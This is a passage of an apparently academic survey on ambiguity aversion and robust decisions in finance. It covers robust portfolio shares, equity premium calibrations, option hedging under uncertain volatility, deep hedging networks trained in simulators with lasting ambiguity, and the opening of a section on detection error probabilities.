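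Better feedback about other players reduces the number of self-confirming outcomes. Greater aversion to uncertainty does not necessarily increase that number, although it does in earlier models where players are averse to ambiguity but do not fear misspecification. Formenti recovers the earlier result by assuming that players observe their own payoffs and by restricting how they measure the distance between beliefs. The analysis covers only stable outcomes, so it does not establish whether players who start with doubts would reach one.

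## Investment portfolios: smaller positions and hedging over time

The farmer and the homeowner began with an exposure and decided how much of it to offset. An investor who begins with cash has nothing to offset and buys shares only for their higher average return. Doubt about that average therefore affects the whole position.

### The share of wealth in a risky asset

Suppose an investor's utility is the logarithm of final wealth. The investor can lend at a safe interest rate r or buy an asset whose average return exceeds r by a premium m and whose volatility is σ, both per year. With a share π of wealth in the asset, log wealth grows on average at the annual rate

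r + π·m − ½·π²·σ²

The last term is there because volatility reduces compound growth (a 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves an investor 4% poorer). The imaginary opponent can change the asset's average return by σ·v a year. This changes the growth rate by π·σ·v, and the penalty is ½·θ·v². Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = −π·σ/θ, so the opponent distorts the premium more when the position is larger. The growth rate plus the penalty is then

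r + π·m − ½·π²·σ²·(1 + 1/θ)

and the best share is

π = m / [ σ²·(1 + 1/θ) ]

With a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, an investor who trusts the model puts 1.5 times their wealth into the asset and borrows the extra half. At θ = 1, the investor puts in 0.75 times their wealth. The worst-case premium is then 3%, and someone who believed in a 3% premium would hold the same amount.

| θ | Share in the asset | Worst-case premium | Growth above r if the premium is 6% | Growth above r if it is 3% |
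|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.50 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.13 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 1/3 | 0.38 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

At θ = 1, the investor gives up 1.1 percentage points of growth a year if the reference model is right and gains 1.1 points if the premium is really 3%. Decades of returns may not be enough to tell which is true. Doubt about the mean matters more here than doubt about volatility because, as Pathak (2002) notes in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, investors can estimate a constant volatility very accurately from frequent prices.

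### Power utility and the scaled penalty

Many investors are more averse to risk than a logarithm implies. Let γ be the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. In the economist Robert Merton's standard model, the best share is m/(γ·σ²) at every level of wealth. A constant θ changes that. For an investor close to the end of their horizon, whose utility is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), Pathak's condition for the best portfolio gives

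π = m / [ σ²·(γ + W^(1−γ)/θ) ]

If γ = 3 and θ = 1, the share is 0.38 when wealth W is 1 and 0.46 when W is 2. Doubt has less effect on a richer investor because θ is measured in utils, and losing 1% of wealth lowers a rich investor's utility by less than a poor investor's.

Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, removed this effect by multiplying θ by (1 − γ)·V, where V is the value of the investor's problem. That product is the number of utils at stake per unit of proportional change in wealth, so the penalty no longer depends on how rich the investor is. The share becomes

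π = m / [ σ²·(γ + 1/θ) ]

With γ = 3 and θ = 1, the share of wealth in the risky asset is 0.38 however rich the investor is, and the worst-case premium is 4.5%. An investor with no doubts about the reference model and a risk aversion of γ + 1/θ would choose the same share.

Pathak argues that the scaling cuts the preferences off from their foundation. The theorem that links multiplier preferences to a fixed entropy budget, and so to the maxmin rule, requires a constant θ. Pathak prefers a limit τ on relative entropy at each instant, a case that Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein had already solved. The opponent then always lowers the premium by σ·√(2τ), and the share is

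π = [ m − σ·√(2τ) ] / (γ·σ²)

For a log investor with √(2τ) = 0.15, this gives the same 0.75 as θ = 1 in the original example. But the two rules respond differently when the market changes:

| Premium | Volatility | Share with no doubt | Share with θ = 1 | Share with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9% | 20% | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
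| 6% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |

When the premium is positive, an investor always buys some of the risky asset under the penalty but may stay out of the market under the fixed limit.

Pathak is right that Maenhout's rule needs its own justification. But the scaling resembles Hansen and Miao's adjustment of ξ to the length of a period, since both keep an arbitrary choice of units from determining how cautious the decision maker is. An investor whose doubts about the premium faded merely because they had become rich would be harder to explain.

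The equivalence with higher risk aversion also depends on having only one risky asset. With two, an investor may distrust one more than the other. Suppose a volatile asset has a premium of 12% and a volatility of 40%, a calmer one has a premium of 2% and a volatility of 10%, and their correlation is 0.5. A log investor with no doubts puts 0.67 of their wealth into each. If doubt lowers the worst-case premium on the volatile asset to 9%, its share falls to 0.42 but the calmer asset's share rises to 1.17, so the total goes up. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, likewise find that a robust investor may hold more risky assets in total than under Merton's rule, with more of one and less of the other.

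### Hedging against changes in the outlook

The discussion so far assumes a constant premium. If the premium can change, a long-term investor also cares how an asset performs when the outlook for future returns changes. The part of the portfolio that responds to this concern is the intertemporal hedging demand. The rest, the myopic demand, is what the investor would hold if only next period's wealth mattered.

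Hedging demand can be positive or negative, depending on how share returns move with expected future returns. When share prices jump, dividend yields fall, and because yields help predict returns, expected future returns fall too. Shares then pay off just as the outlook worsens, so an investor with γ above 1 holds extra shares as a hedge. Learning has the opposite effect. If the investor doesn't know the average return, a good year raises their estimate of it. Shares then pay off as the outlook improves, so the same investor holds fewer of them.

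In *Robust Portfolio Rules and Detection-Error Probabilities for a Mean-Reverting Risk Premium* (2006), Maenhout studied a risk premium that drifts back towards its average. Doubt reduces the total share in equities, but hedging makes up a larger proportion of that share. Doubt has a smaller effect than when returns are independent over time, because the worst-case model is easier to tell apart from the reference model.

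Chen, Ju and Miao (2013), in *Dynamic asset allocation with ambiguous return predictability*, combine prediction with learning. Their investor has two models of American share returns, estimated from annual data for 1927 to 2010. In one, returns are unpredictable. In the other, a higher dividend yield predicts higher returns, although it explains only about 6% of their variation. The investor has recursive smooth ambiguity preferences, a 40-year horizon and a γ of 5, and cannot borrow or sell short. A second parameter, η, measures aversion to differences between models. It is 80 in the main case, while a value of 5 would make the investor neutral towards ambiguity.

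The table gives the percentage of wealth in shares when the investor thinks there is a 10% chance that returns are unpredictable. Low and high yields are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Dividend yield | Certain that returns are predictable | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse | Hedging as % of neutral holding | Hedging as % of averse holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.1 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 51.1 | 46.0 |
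| Average | 66.5 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| High | 100.0 | 62.7 | 42.6 | 0.7 | −16.7 |

An investor certain that returns are unpredictable would hold 35.8% at any yield. The ambiguity-averse investor holds less when the yield is high than when it is average, even though a high yield predicts higher returns under the model they think is far more likely.

Ambiguity-averse investors act at the margin as if the less favourable model were more likely than they believe. To get the odds they act on, take the ratio of what they expect to achieve under the better model to what they expect under the worse one, raise it to the power η − γ, and multiply their ordinary odds on the worse model by the result. Suppose η − γ is 75 and a high yield makes them 3% better off if returns are predictable than if they are not. Then 1.03 to the power 75 is about 9, and a 10% chance that returns are unpredictable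 counts as roughly 50%. If a good year lowers that chance to 5%, it counts as 33%. A small change in belief thus causes a large change in the outlook they act on. Since that outlook improves just when shares have done well, they hold fewer shares as a hedge.

This hedging accounts for the smaller part of the difference, although Chen and colleagues give it a key role. When the yield is high, the ambiguity-averse investor holds 20 percentage points less than the neutral one. Hedging explains 7 to 8 of these points, and lower myopic demand explains the rest. Following the neutral strategy can be as bad for an ambiguity-averse investor as losing more than 15% of initial wealth, but only when the yield is high and the investor is fairly sure that returns are predictable. In most other conditions, greater risk aversion has nearly the same effect as ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-neutral investor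 with a γ of 5.76 would hold 24.2%, 45.6% and 54.1% in the three rows of the table, and only the last figure is far from the ambiguity-averse investor's choice.

Guan, Liang and Xia (2023), in *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection for Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, isolate the effect of learning. Their investor knows that the average return is constant but not what it is, and has a normal second-order prior on it. Because the preferences are not recursive, and so not dynamically consistent, Guan and colleagues look for a strategy that the investor never has a reason to abandon, given that the investor will follow it later. They use daily values of the S&P 500 share index from 2017 to 2021 to set the average return at 17.2%, the volatility at 19.2% and the standard deviation of the prior at 12.1%. The investment horizon is two years.

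The investor has exponential utility, and φ(x) is −(−x)^α/α, so α = 1 means ambiguity neutrality and α above 1 means ambiguity aversion. In the closed-form solution, hedging demand is −44% of myopic demand at α = 1 and about −55% at α = 1.5. Learning alone removes almost half of the myopic position, and this amount of ambiguity aversion removes about another tenth of myopic demand. At α = 1 the total position is σ²/(σ² + T·s²) times myopic demand, where T is the horizon and s is the standard deviation of the prior. With a ten-year horizon, it would be 20% of myopic demand. As α grows without limit, the investor stops holding shares.

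Guan and colleagues find that a wider prior lowers the part of hedging demand that comes from ambiguity even when α is between 0 and 1, where φ is convex and the investor counts as liking ambiguity. They explain that such an investor likes differences between models in expected utility but still dislikes the corresponding differences in money. The investor's attitude to ambiguity therefore depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does under Hara and Honda's definition of neutrality.

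### When ambiguity aversion raises demand

It seems obvious that someone who becomes more averse to ambiguity will buy less of an ambiguous asset. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, gives a counterexample with two models of an asset's return:

| Return | −100% | −25% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 15% | – | 35% | – | 30% |
| Model B | 20% | – | 20% | – | 60% | – |

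Both models give an average return of 40%, but returns are riskier under A. The investor has a wealth of 2 and gives A a weight of 5%. Each unit of final wealth is worth 1 util up to a wealth of 3, and 0.3 utils beyond that.

An ambiguity-neutral investor puts exactly 1 into the asset, which brings wealth to 3 in the best outcome under model B. Each further unit invested would lower expected utility by 0.02 under model B but raise it by 0.14 under model A. The investor is worse off under A (2.35 utils against 2.40), so ambiguity aversion raises the effective weight on A. Once that weight passes 13%, the investor buys more. With an exponential φ, this happens when ξ falls below about 0.05. The investment is 1.204 at ξ = 0.02 and rises to 4/3 as ξ approaches zero, where expected utility is the same under both models. The extra investment is a hedge because it raises expected utility under A,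 the model in which the investor is worse off.

Ambiguity aversion can lead an investor to buy more of an ambiguous asset. Gollier compares this to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. Ambiguity aversion makes the investor more pessimistic at the margin, so the asset is less attractive, but it also makes the investor effectively poorer, which can raise demand. Economists had known since the 1970s that a worse or riskier distribution of returns does not always make a risk-averse investor buy less.

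Greater ambiguity aversion is sure to lower demand for the risky asset if relative risk aversion is at most 1 and the models can be ranked so that each gives a better chance than the one before of exceeding any given return. The same limit on risk aversion applies to people with power utility if the models have the same mean and differ only in riskiness. Gollier does not find this limit very convincing, because most estimates of risk aversion are above 1.

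Under a stronger ranking of the models, greater ambiguity aversion reduces demand for every risk-averse investor. This ranking requires that higher observed returns favour the better model over the worse one more strongly. Normal distributions with the same volatility and different means satisfy this. With a normal second-order prior and exponential utility, demand is the average premium divided by W/λ + B/ξ, as in the hedge ratio formula when there is no exposure to offset. If W is 0.04 and B is 0.01 per unit of the asset, the average premium is 6% and λ = 1, an investor with ξ = λ buys 1.2 units, while one with ξ = λ/4 buys 0.75.

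Gollier expects exceptions to be rare, and calculations by Chen and colleagues suggest that they are also small under realistic conditions. Suppose the dividend yield is average and the investor thinks there is a 90% chance that returns are unpredictable. With γ = 2, raising η from 2 to 100 increases the share in equities from 92.5% to 94.6%. The usual result is therefore a good guide when the doubt is about a single asset's average return, but not when the models differ in the shape of the distribution.

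Gollier also proves that demand for shares is positive whenever the average premium is positive, however strong the ambiguity aversion. Smooth preferences therefore do not by themselves explain why many households own no shares. They can explain it if taking part in the market has a fixed cost, because ambiguity aversion lowers the benefit of investing, possibly below that cost.

### From portfolios to prices

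Investors must together hold all the shares in the market, so if doubt makes them want fewer, prices fall until the average return is high enough for them to hold the full supply. Suppose all investors are identical, have log utility and keep all their wealth in shares. For them to choose this, the equity premium must be σ²·(1 + 1/θ). With a volatility σ of 20%, the premium is 4% without doubt, 6% at θ = 2 and 8% at θ = 1. Maenhout reports that reasonable parameters produce a premium of 4% to 6%, and that doubt also lowers the safe interest rate. A natural explanation is that people who fear low growth want to save more.

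This calculation assumes that people's consumption is as volatile as the share market. But total consumption is much smoother, which makes the high average return on shares hard to explain (the equity premium puzzle). In the standard model, the premium divided by volatility is at most about γ times the standard deviation of consumption growth. A 6% premium with 20% volatility gives a ratio of 0.3, so if consumption growth has a standard deviation of 1% a year, γ has to be at least 30, far above most estimates.

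Investors also demand compensation for doubt. For a log investor who distrusts the growth rate, the limit on compensation is the standard deviation of consumption growth plus the size of the opponent's shift v. A v of −0.29 is enough to match the compensation demanded by an investor with a γ of 30. This shift lowers average growth by only 0.29 percentage points, so an investor who expects growth of 2% a year would be guarding against growth of about 1.7%.

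Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) made this argument in *Doubts or Variability?*. Thomas Tallarini had matched American asset prices with a risk aversion of about 50, and they reinterpreted that number as doubt about consumption growth. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.5%, this doubt is equivalent to guarding against annual growth about half a percentage point lower than the reference model predicts. The reinterpretation leaves prices the same but changes what they imply about welfare. If most of the premium compensates investors for doubt, it does not measure how much people would gain from a smoother economy.

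In these calculations the compensation is constant, whereas in reality it appears to rise in recessions. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) explains this variation by doubt about how long changes in growth last. Its representative investor has a set of structured models and also fears that all of them are wrong. The investor fears that weak growth will persist and that strong growth will soon slow down. The worst-case model therefore changes with the state of the economy, and so does the compensation for each shock, even though the investor's preferences stay the same.

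Ju and Miao (2012), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, get similar variation from smooth ambiguity preferences. Their investor cannot observe whether the economy is in a high-growth or low-growth regime and infers this from consumption. With a γ of 2 and an η of about 9, the model matches the average equity premium, the average safe interest rate and the volatility of the premium.

Gollier shows that the effect of ambiguity aversion on demand for stocks depends on which models investors consider. Under the conditions where ambiguity aversion reduces demand, it also raises the equity premium. Without those conditions, it can lower the premium. If the models differ in average growth, ambiguity aversion raises the prices of claims that pay off in bad times. If they differ only in riskiness, it raises the prices of claims that pay off in very good or very bad times.

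### What a good fit to prices can show

These calibrations show that a small amount of doubt is enough to produce large premiums, but not that investors have that doubt. Average prices cannot distinguish doubt from the high risk aversion of Tallarini's investor. Changes over time are more informative, because constant risk aversion does not explain why compensation would rise in recessions. However, risk aversion that rises in recessions would also explain it.

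In their survey *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004) ask whether non-standard preferences are "an excuse for free parameters". One test is whether the same parameter value works in more than one setting. Ju and Miao's η is about 9, while Chen, Ju and Miao use 80 in preferences of the same form, also with annual periods. They chose 80 to fit the premiums people pay to avoid ambiguity in laboratory bets, assuming the prize is worth 1% of a person's wealth. With γ = 5, an η of 80 then implies a premium of 18.2% of the bet's expected value. If the prize is worth only 0.5% of wealth, the implied premium is 9.3%, just below the 10% to 20% typical in experiments, so fitting them would take an even higher η. In Ju and Miao's model, an investor with an η of 80 or more would probably demand a much larger equity premium than the one in the data.

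## Hedging options when volatility is uncertain

A trader who has sold an option and hedges it with shares worries mostly about volatility, unlike investors who buy shares for their return, who worry mostly about the average return. The average return has little effect on the hedge, but an error in volatility directly affects the trader's profit or loss.

### Delta hedging and gamma

In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, a share's volatility is constant and known. A one-year call option with a strike price of $100 gives its owner the right to buy a share for $100 in a year's time. If the share now trades at $100, volatility is 20% and the interest rate is zero, the call is worth $7.97. Its delta, the change in its value when the share price rises by $1, is 0.54. A trader who has sold the call can offset small price moves by holding 0.54 shares. Delta changes with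 the share price, so the trader has to keep adjusting the holding. If the model is right and the trader adjusts continuously, this delta hedge reproduces the option's payoff exactly.

Gamma is the change in delta when the share price rises by $1, here about 0.02. Because of gamma, the seller has to buy shares after the price rises and sell them after it falls, which loses a little on every swing. The price of the option covers these losses if the actual volatility σ equals the reference volatility σ₀. Otherwise, the trader makes a profit at the annual rate

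½·G·(σ₀² − σ²)

where G is the cash gamma, gamma times the square of the share price. In the example G is about $198, so a volatility of 24% instead of 20% costs the trader money at a rate of $1.75 a year. G is close to zero when it is almost certain whether the option will pay. It is largest when the share price is near the strike and the option is about to expire.

### Why relative entropy excludes this doubt

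Suppose the trader wants to guard against a volatility of 25% with a relative entropy penalty. Each observed return adds 0.058 to the relative entropy between the two models, however short the interval it covers. Over a month, the total is 1.2 with daily returns and about 476 with returns taken every minute. In continuous time the total is infinite, so no penalty parameter, however small, lets the opponent change the volatility. By contrast, changing the average return by six percentage points a year gives a relative entropy of about 0.004 over a month at any sampling frequency.

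This is why work with relative entropy penalties has mostly dealt with portfolio choice and doubt about expected returns, as Herrmann, Muhle-Karbe and Seifried (2016) point out in *Hedging with Small Uncertainty Aversion*. Frequent price data give a precise estimate of past volatility, but the option seller needs to know next month's.

### The uncertain volatility model

Marco Avellaneda, Arnon Levy and Antonio Parás, and separately Terry Lyons, proposed a worst-case approach in 1995. In their uncertain volatility model, the trader assumes only that volatility stays within a band, and looks for the cheapest hedge that never loses money, however volatility moves within that band. This amounts to the maxmin rule combined with unlimited risk aversion.

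For a call or a put (the right to sell at the strike), a seller asks for the Black–Scholes price at the top of the volatility band, and a buyer bids the price at the bottom. With a band from 18% to 22%, the one-year call has a bid price of $7.17 and an ask price of $8.76.

The trader has to choose the band. A band from 10% to 40% would cover most volatilities an ordinary share could have, but the bid and ask would be $3.99 and $15.85, and nobody would trade at those prices. A narrow band gives competitive prices but no protection if volatility leaves it. The method also treats every volatility inside the band as equally plausible, and it always uses an end of the band, even when the share price is so far from the strike that volatility hardly affects the option's value. Herrmann and colleagues argue that traders worry about a wrong volatility mainly when it would cost them a lot.

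### Penalising squared deviations

Herrmann and colleagues therefore use variational preferences with a different penalty. Their reference model gives the volatility σ₀ for each time and share price, and the trader fits it to the market prices of traded options. The opponent can choose another volatility σ but incurs a penalty of ½·θ·(σ − σ₀)² per year. (They write ψ for 1/θ, so a large ψ means a lot of doubt.) They express the penalty in dollars by multiplying it by the trader's marginal utility. Like Maenhout's scaling for portfolios, this stops doubt from fading just because the trader gets richer.

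The new penalty is closely related to relative entropy. For small deviations, the relative entropy of each return is roughly the square of the percentage error in volatility. If the penalty parameter shrinks in proportion to the time between returns, the total penalty stays finite as that time approaches zero and becomes a squared-deviation penalty. Hansen and Miao rescaled ξ in the same way to keep ambiguity aversion from vanishing over short periods.

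To find the cost of doubt, suppose the opponent raises volatility by a small amount x. The delta-hedged seller loses about σ₀·G·x a year, and the opponent pays ½·θ·x². The best choice for the opponent is

x = σ₀·G/θ

which leaves the seller with a net loss of (σ₀·G)²/(2θ) a year. Adding this up until expiry and averaging over price paths under the reference model gives the premium that the seller needs on top of the Black–Scholes price:

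premium ≈ [1/(2θ)]·E[ ∫ (σ₀·G)² dt ]

A buyer needs an equal discount, so the bid-ask spread is twice the premium. The premium and discount do not depend on the trader's risk aversion, because the delta hedge removes all risk under the reference model, so they compensate only for doubt about that model.

For an ordinary call or put with constant reference volatility, the average in this formula equals K²·P·(1 − P), where K is the strike and P is the probability under the reference model that the option will pay. The premium is therefore highest when the option is about equally likely to pay or not. With θ = 1,000, this premium is $1.24 for the one-year call.

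### The example with 20% volatility

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate their formula with a one-year put with a strike of $100, a reference volatility of 20% and θ = 1,000, smoothing the payoff slightly around the strike. When the share price is $100, the formula gives the same spread as the uncertain volatility model with a band from 17.04% to 22.96%. As the share price moves away from the strike, the spread falls faster under the penalty than in the uncertain volatility model. They also compare the formula with a band from 18% to 22%, and the next table uses that band to make the comparison for a put without smoothing.

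| Share price | Spread with the penalty | Spread with a band of 18% to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| $80 | $0.99 | $0.76 |
| $100 | $2.48 | $1.59 |
| $120 | $1.65 | $1.14 |
| $160 | $0.12 | $0.13 |

The penalty gives a wider spread near the strike and a slightly narrower one far from it. The worst-case volatility is also higher near the strike. At the start of the year, it is almost 24% with the share at $100 but only 20.1% with the share at $60.

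The premium also scales differently with the size of the position under the two methods. Under the uncertain volatility model, a trader who sells two options instead of one needs twice the premium. Under the penalty, the trader needs four times as much because the formula squares the cash gamma. For two of the one-year calls the total is $4.97, so a trader who has already sold one needs $3.73 more for the second. The penalty seems a reasonable description of a dealer who becomes reluctant to add to a large position. But, as with multiplier preferences, pessimism grows with the stakes even when the evidence is unchanged.

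These formulas are approximations for small doubt and become unreliable near expiry. One week before expiry, with the share price at the strike, θ = 1,000 implies a worst-case volatility of about 48%, a large change from 20%. Herrmann and colleagues' proof requires cash gamma to stay bounded, which is why the payoff is smoothed.

### An adjusted delta

Doubt changes the hedge as well as the price. The trader should hold the ordinary delta plus the change in the premium when the share price rises by $1. For the seller of the one-year call, this gives:

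| Share price | Ordinary delta | Adjusted delta |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| $120 | 0.844 | 0.809 |

Below the strike, a rising share price brings the trader closer to the region where a wrong volatility does the most damage, so the trader holds extra shares, which profit if the price rises. Above the strike, a falling price has this effect, so the trader holds fewer shares. The adjustment thus hedges against becoming more exposed to model error. Its benefit is small because the ordinary delta hedge already achieves the best result to first order in the amount of doubt, and the adjustment improves only the next term.

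Herrmann and colleagues extend the formulas, by a less rigorous argument, to several kinds of option that depend on the path of the share price. The premium still depends on accumulated squared cash gamma for options on the average or maximum price, and for barrier options, which become worthless if the price reaches a set level. For options on realised variance, the trader also has to include the sensitivity of the option's value to the variance recorded so far.

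### Hedging with other options

Trading shares cannot reduce the premium because shares have no gamma, but trading other options can. If the trader can buy liquid options at the reference model's prices, the premium depends on the net cash gamma of the whole book. The trader then chooses the option quantities that minimize the accumulated square of this net cash gamma.

Suppose the trader has sold the one-year call with a strike of $100 and can buy one-year calls with strikes of $90 and $110. The best purchase is 0.52 of the $90 call and 0.49 of the $110 call, which lowers the premium from $1.24 to $0.48. Buying an option with the same strike and expiry as the one sold would reduce it to zero.

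The smallest achievable premium also measures how much a book depends on the model. Herrmann and colleagues show that it satisfies slightly modified versions of four conditions proposed by Rama Cont. These require, among other things, that liquid options carry no model uncertainty and that combining two books does not increase the average uncertainty.

### Recalibration and delta–vega hedging

In this scheme the trader buys the options once and keeps the same reference model until expiry. In practice, traders constantly update the volatility in their model to match the price of a liquid option. The volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula reproduces that price is the option's implied volatility, and an option's vega is the change in its value when this volatility rises. Traders keep buying and selling options to hold the total vega of their books near zero. The option specialist Riccardo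 Rebonato described such hedging as "on conceptually rather shaky ground", because a model with a constant, known volatility gives no reason to hedge against changes in it.

In *Model Uncertainty, Recalibration, and the Emergence of Delta-Vega Hedging*, Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe (2017) show that doubt about the model gives traders a reason to delta-vega hedge. At each moment, the trader's reference model is a Black–Scholes model with volatility equal to the current implied volatility of a liquid call. The opponent can now change the share's actual volatility, the drift of implied volatility, and two kinds of random movement in implied volatility, one linked to the share price and one independent of it. Each change carries a quadratic penalty, and together the changes must leave the call's price without drift.

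Under the reference model alone, the number of calls makes no difference, since any delta-neutral combination of shares and calls replicates the option. But if implied volatility can move independently of the share price, any remaining vega exposes the trader to those movements. A risk-averse trader therefore holds enough calls to bring vega to zero and then enough shares to bring delta to zero. This delta–vega hedge is optimal to first order in the amount of doubt, whatever the trader's utility function.

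Suppose the trader has sold a six-month call and can trade a one-year call, both with strikes equal to the current share price of $100. At 20% volatility, a one-point rise in implied volatility adds 28 cents to the value of the six-month call and 40 cents to the value of the one-year call. For each six-month call sold, the trader buys 0.71 one-year calls and holds 0.15 shares.

This hedge leaves half of the original gamma, so the trader still loses if realised volatility exceeds implied volatility. The remaining premium depends on this mismatch in gamma and on mismatches in two other sensitivities, vanna (how delta changes with volatility) and volga (how vega changes with volatility). If the option sold is a put with the same strike and expiry as the traded call, the mismatches and the first-order premium are all zero, as they should be, because a trader can replicate such a put with the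 call and the share under any model.

Unlike in the earlier case, buyers and sellers generally need different corrections. The size of implied volatility's random moves is zero in the reference model and cannot be negative, so the opponent can only increase it. This hurts traders with negative volga, but the opponent has no equivalent way to hurt those with positive volga.

The result leaves out trading costs. Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe note that even the most liquid options have much wider bid–ask spreads than shares. In several case studies, a frequently rebalanced delta–vega hedge did worse than buying options once and then trading only the share. They suggest adjusting the hedge only when it has moved far enough from its target, but how far is an open question in their setting.

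### Neural networks trained in simulators

For more complicated products and markets, the hedge often has no formula. In 2019, Hans Buehler and colleagues proposed deep hedging, in which a neural network learns a hedging policy from simulated price paths. The network takes past prices as input and outputs the number of shares to hold. Training adjusts it to reduce a measure of the losses at expiry.

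If the simulator always uses the same volatility, the resulting policy suits only that volatility. Engineers therefore commonly draw the volatility at random for each simulated path and hide it from the network. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, point out that the network can still estimate the volatility from prices with growing precision, because it stays fixed along each path. After 64 daily returns, the standard error is only about 9% of the volatility. Training therefore favours policies that rely more and more on their estimate, and these policies do badly if the market then changes.

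Worst-case methods do not necessarily avoid the problem. Mueller and colleagues study an investor who minimises the largest regret over a range of possible average returns, each constant over time. Over a long enough horizon, a near-optimal policy ends up acting almost always as if it had been given the true average. Minimising the worst loss avoids this, but if the range includes zero, the investor never buys anything.

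### Simulators with lasting ambiguity

Mueller and colleagues propose that the amount of ambiguity in a simulator should depend on market conditions, not on how long the hedge has been running. At each date, the hidden parameter has a probability distribution given all past observations. Their condition, stationary ambiguity, requires the random process formed by these distributions to have the same statistical properties at every date. The condition alone is not enough, because a fixed volatility observed over an infinite past leaves no ambiguity at any date and so also satisfies it.

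In their main simulator, the hidden parameter has a 1% chance of being redrawn at random each day and otherwise stays constant, so about half of the 64-day paths have no redraw. The network also receives a period of earlier prices before it starts to hedge, so that it does not begin with unrealistically little information.

More frequent redraws do not always help. If the simulator draws a new volatility every day, past prices contain no information about the current one, and the simulated paths no longer resemble a market with stable volatility. Policies trained on these paths do worse when volatility is constant. Hiding past prices from the network also preserves ambiguity, but the policy cannot respond when volatility is high, which is when a poor hedge costs the most.

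Mueller and colleagues compared networks trained in the two simulators, one that fixes the parameter on each path and one that occasionally redraws it. In the first test, the networks hedged a straddle, which pays the size of the share's move in either direction, and the uncertain parameter was volatility. When volatility was constant and the networks had been given no earlier prices, both kinds of network worked over a much wider range of volatilities than a Black–Scholes hedge using the average volatility. Those trained with a fixed parameter did slightly better.

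The difference appeared when the networks observed 64 days of prices at one volatility and then hedged at another. The fixed-parameter policy did worst when a calm period came before a turbulent one. To see why, the researchers trained small networks to read a volatility estimate from each policy's internal memory. After volatility jumped from 10% to 30%, the redraw policy's estimate moved quickly and its uncertainty band widened, while the fixed-parameter policy's estimate moved slowly and its band stayed narrow.

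They repeated the comparison with uncertainty about the correlation between a share's price and its volatility, and again with uncertainty about the volatilities and correlation of two shares. The next table gives the risk of each policy, as a percentage of the initial share price, in the two most extreme cases. The risk measure averages the losses, with extra weight on large ones, and includes the cost of paying out on the option.

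| Uncertain parameter | Redraw policy's best case: fixed | Redraw policy's best case: redraw | Fixed policy's best case: fixed | Fixed policy's best case: redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 16.42 | 14.94 | 5.42 | 5.93 |
| Price–volatility correlation | 18.47 | 16.98 | 21.41 | 21.46 |
| Volatilities and correlation of two shares | 4.77 | 3.79 | 0.81 | 1.16 |

In absolute terms, the redraw policy gains more in its best case than it loses in its worst. But inside the simulators, the two policies perform almost equally on average. For volatility, the risks were 10.31 for the fixed policy and 10.33 for the redraw policy in the fixed-parameter simulator, and 10.19 and 10.15 in the simulator with redraws. The averages barely reflect the difference between the policies because large shifts are rare even with redraws.

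These policies are robust because of the paths they trained on, not because of ambiguity aversion. The training objective treats the choice of parameter and the price path as one lottery, much as an expected utility maximiser uses the predictive distribution. Mueller and colleagues note that their simulator would also work with recursive smooth ambiguity preferences, but training would be harder because it would require explicitly calculating beliefs about the hidden parameter. Adam Jones and colleagues have trained hedging networks with smooth ambiguity preferences, using clusters of similar price paths as the candidate models.

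### Tests on share prices

The researchers also tested the policies on the shares in the S&P 100 index of large American companies at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatilities using prices from 2006 to 2015, then hedged ten kinds of option over every 128-day window from 2016 to 2025. They compared the policies with two Black–Scholes delta hedges. One estimated volatility from an equally weighted average of past squared returns, and the other gave more weight to recent returns.

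For calls, puts, straddles and strangles, all four methods had about the same risk, though the fixed-parameter policy's was slightly lower. For the other six products, which included digital and barrier options, the redraw policy had the lowest risk, often by a large margin. In the tenth of windows in which volatility changed most, the redraw policy was again the best overall, but for five of the ten products the fixed-parameter policy did worse than the simple hedge based on recent returns.

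These results support training with lasting ambiguity for products whose hedges are sensitive to volatility, but they give little reason to replace a simple delta hedge for an ordinary call. The evidence is also weaker than the same number of independent windows would provide, because the windows overlap and large American shares tend to become volatile together. The tests leave out trading costs.

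The comparison may be unfair to the fixed-parameter method too. A bank could retrain the network every day with an updated distribution of volatilities, which would probably narrow the gap. Mueller and colleagues did not test this because it would have required a separate network for every share and date. They chose the 1% redraw probability by judgement, although a fairly wide range of values worked well in their simulations.

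In all these tests, the networks could trade only the shares. Mueller and colleagues expect the gap to be larger if a policy can also trade options. After a calm period, a fixed-parameter policy might sell options to profit from low volatility and would then lose heavily if volatility suddenly rose.

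## Measuring the doubt: detection tests, choices and experiments

The examples of the trader, the farmer and the investor used arbitrary penalty parameters. Real users need a basis for setting them, and the two main sources are statistical tests and people's choices. Tests show how much doubt about a model the data allow, while choices show how much doubt people act on. The two can differ because people may worry more or less than the evidence justifies. Hansen and Sargent treat setting the penalties as a step outside decision theory.

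### Detection error probabilities

Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent developed a method based on how easily data could expose the worst-case model:

1. Pick a value of θ, solve the decision problem and find the worst-case model.
2. Simulate many data sets from the reference model, each as long as the real one. Count how often a likelihood ratio test wrongly favours the worst-case model, which happens when the data are more probable under that model.
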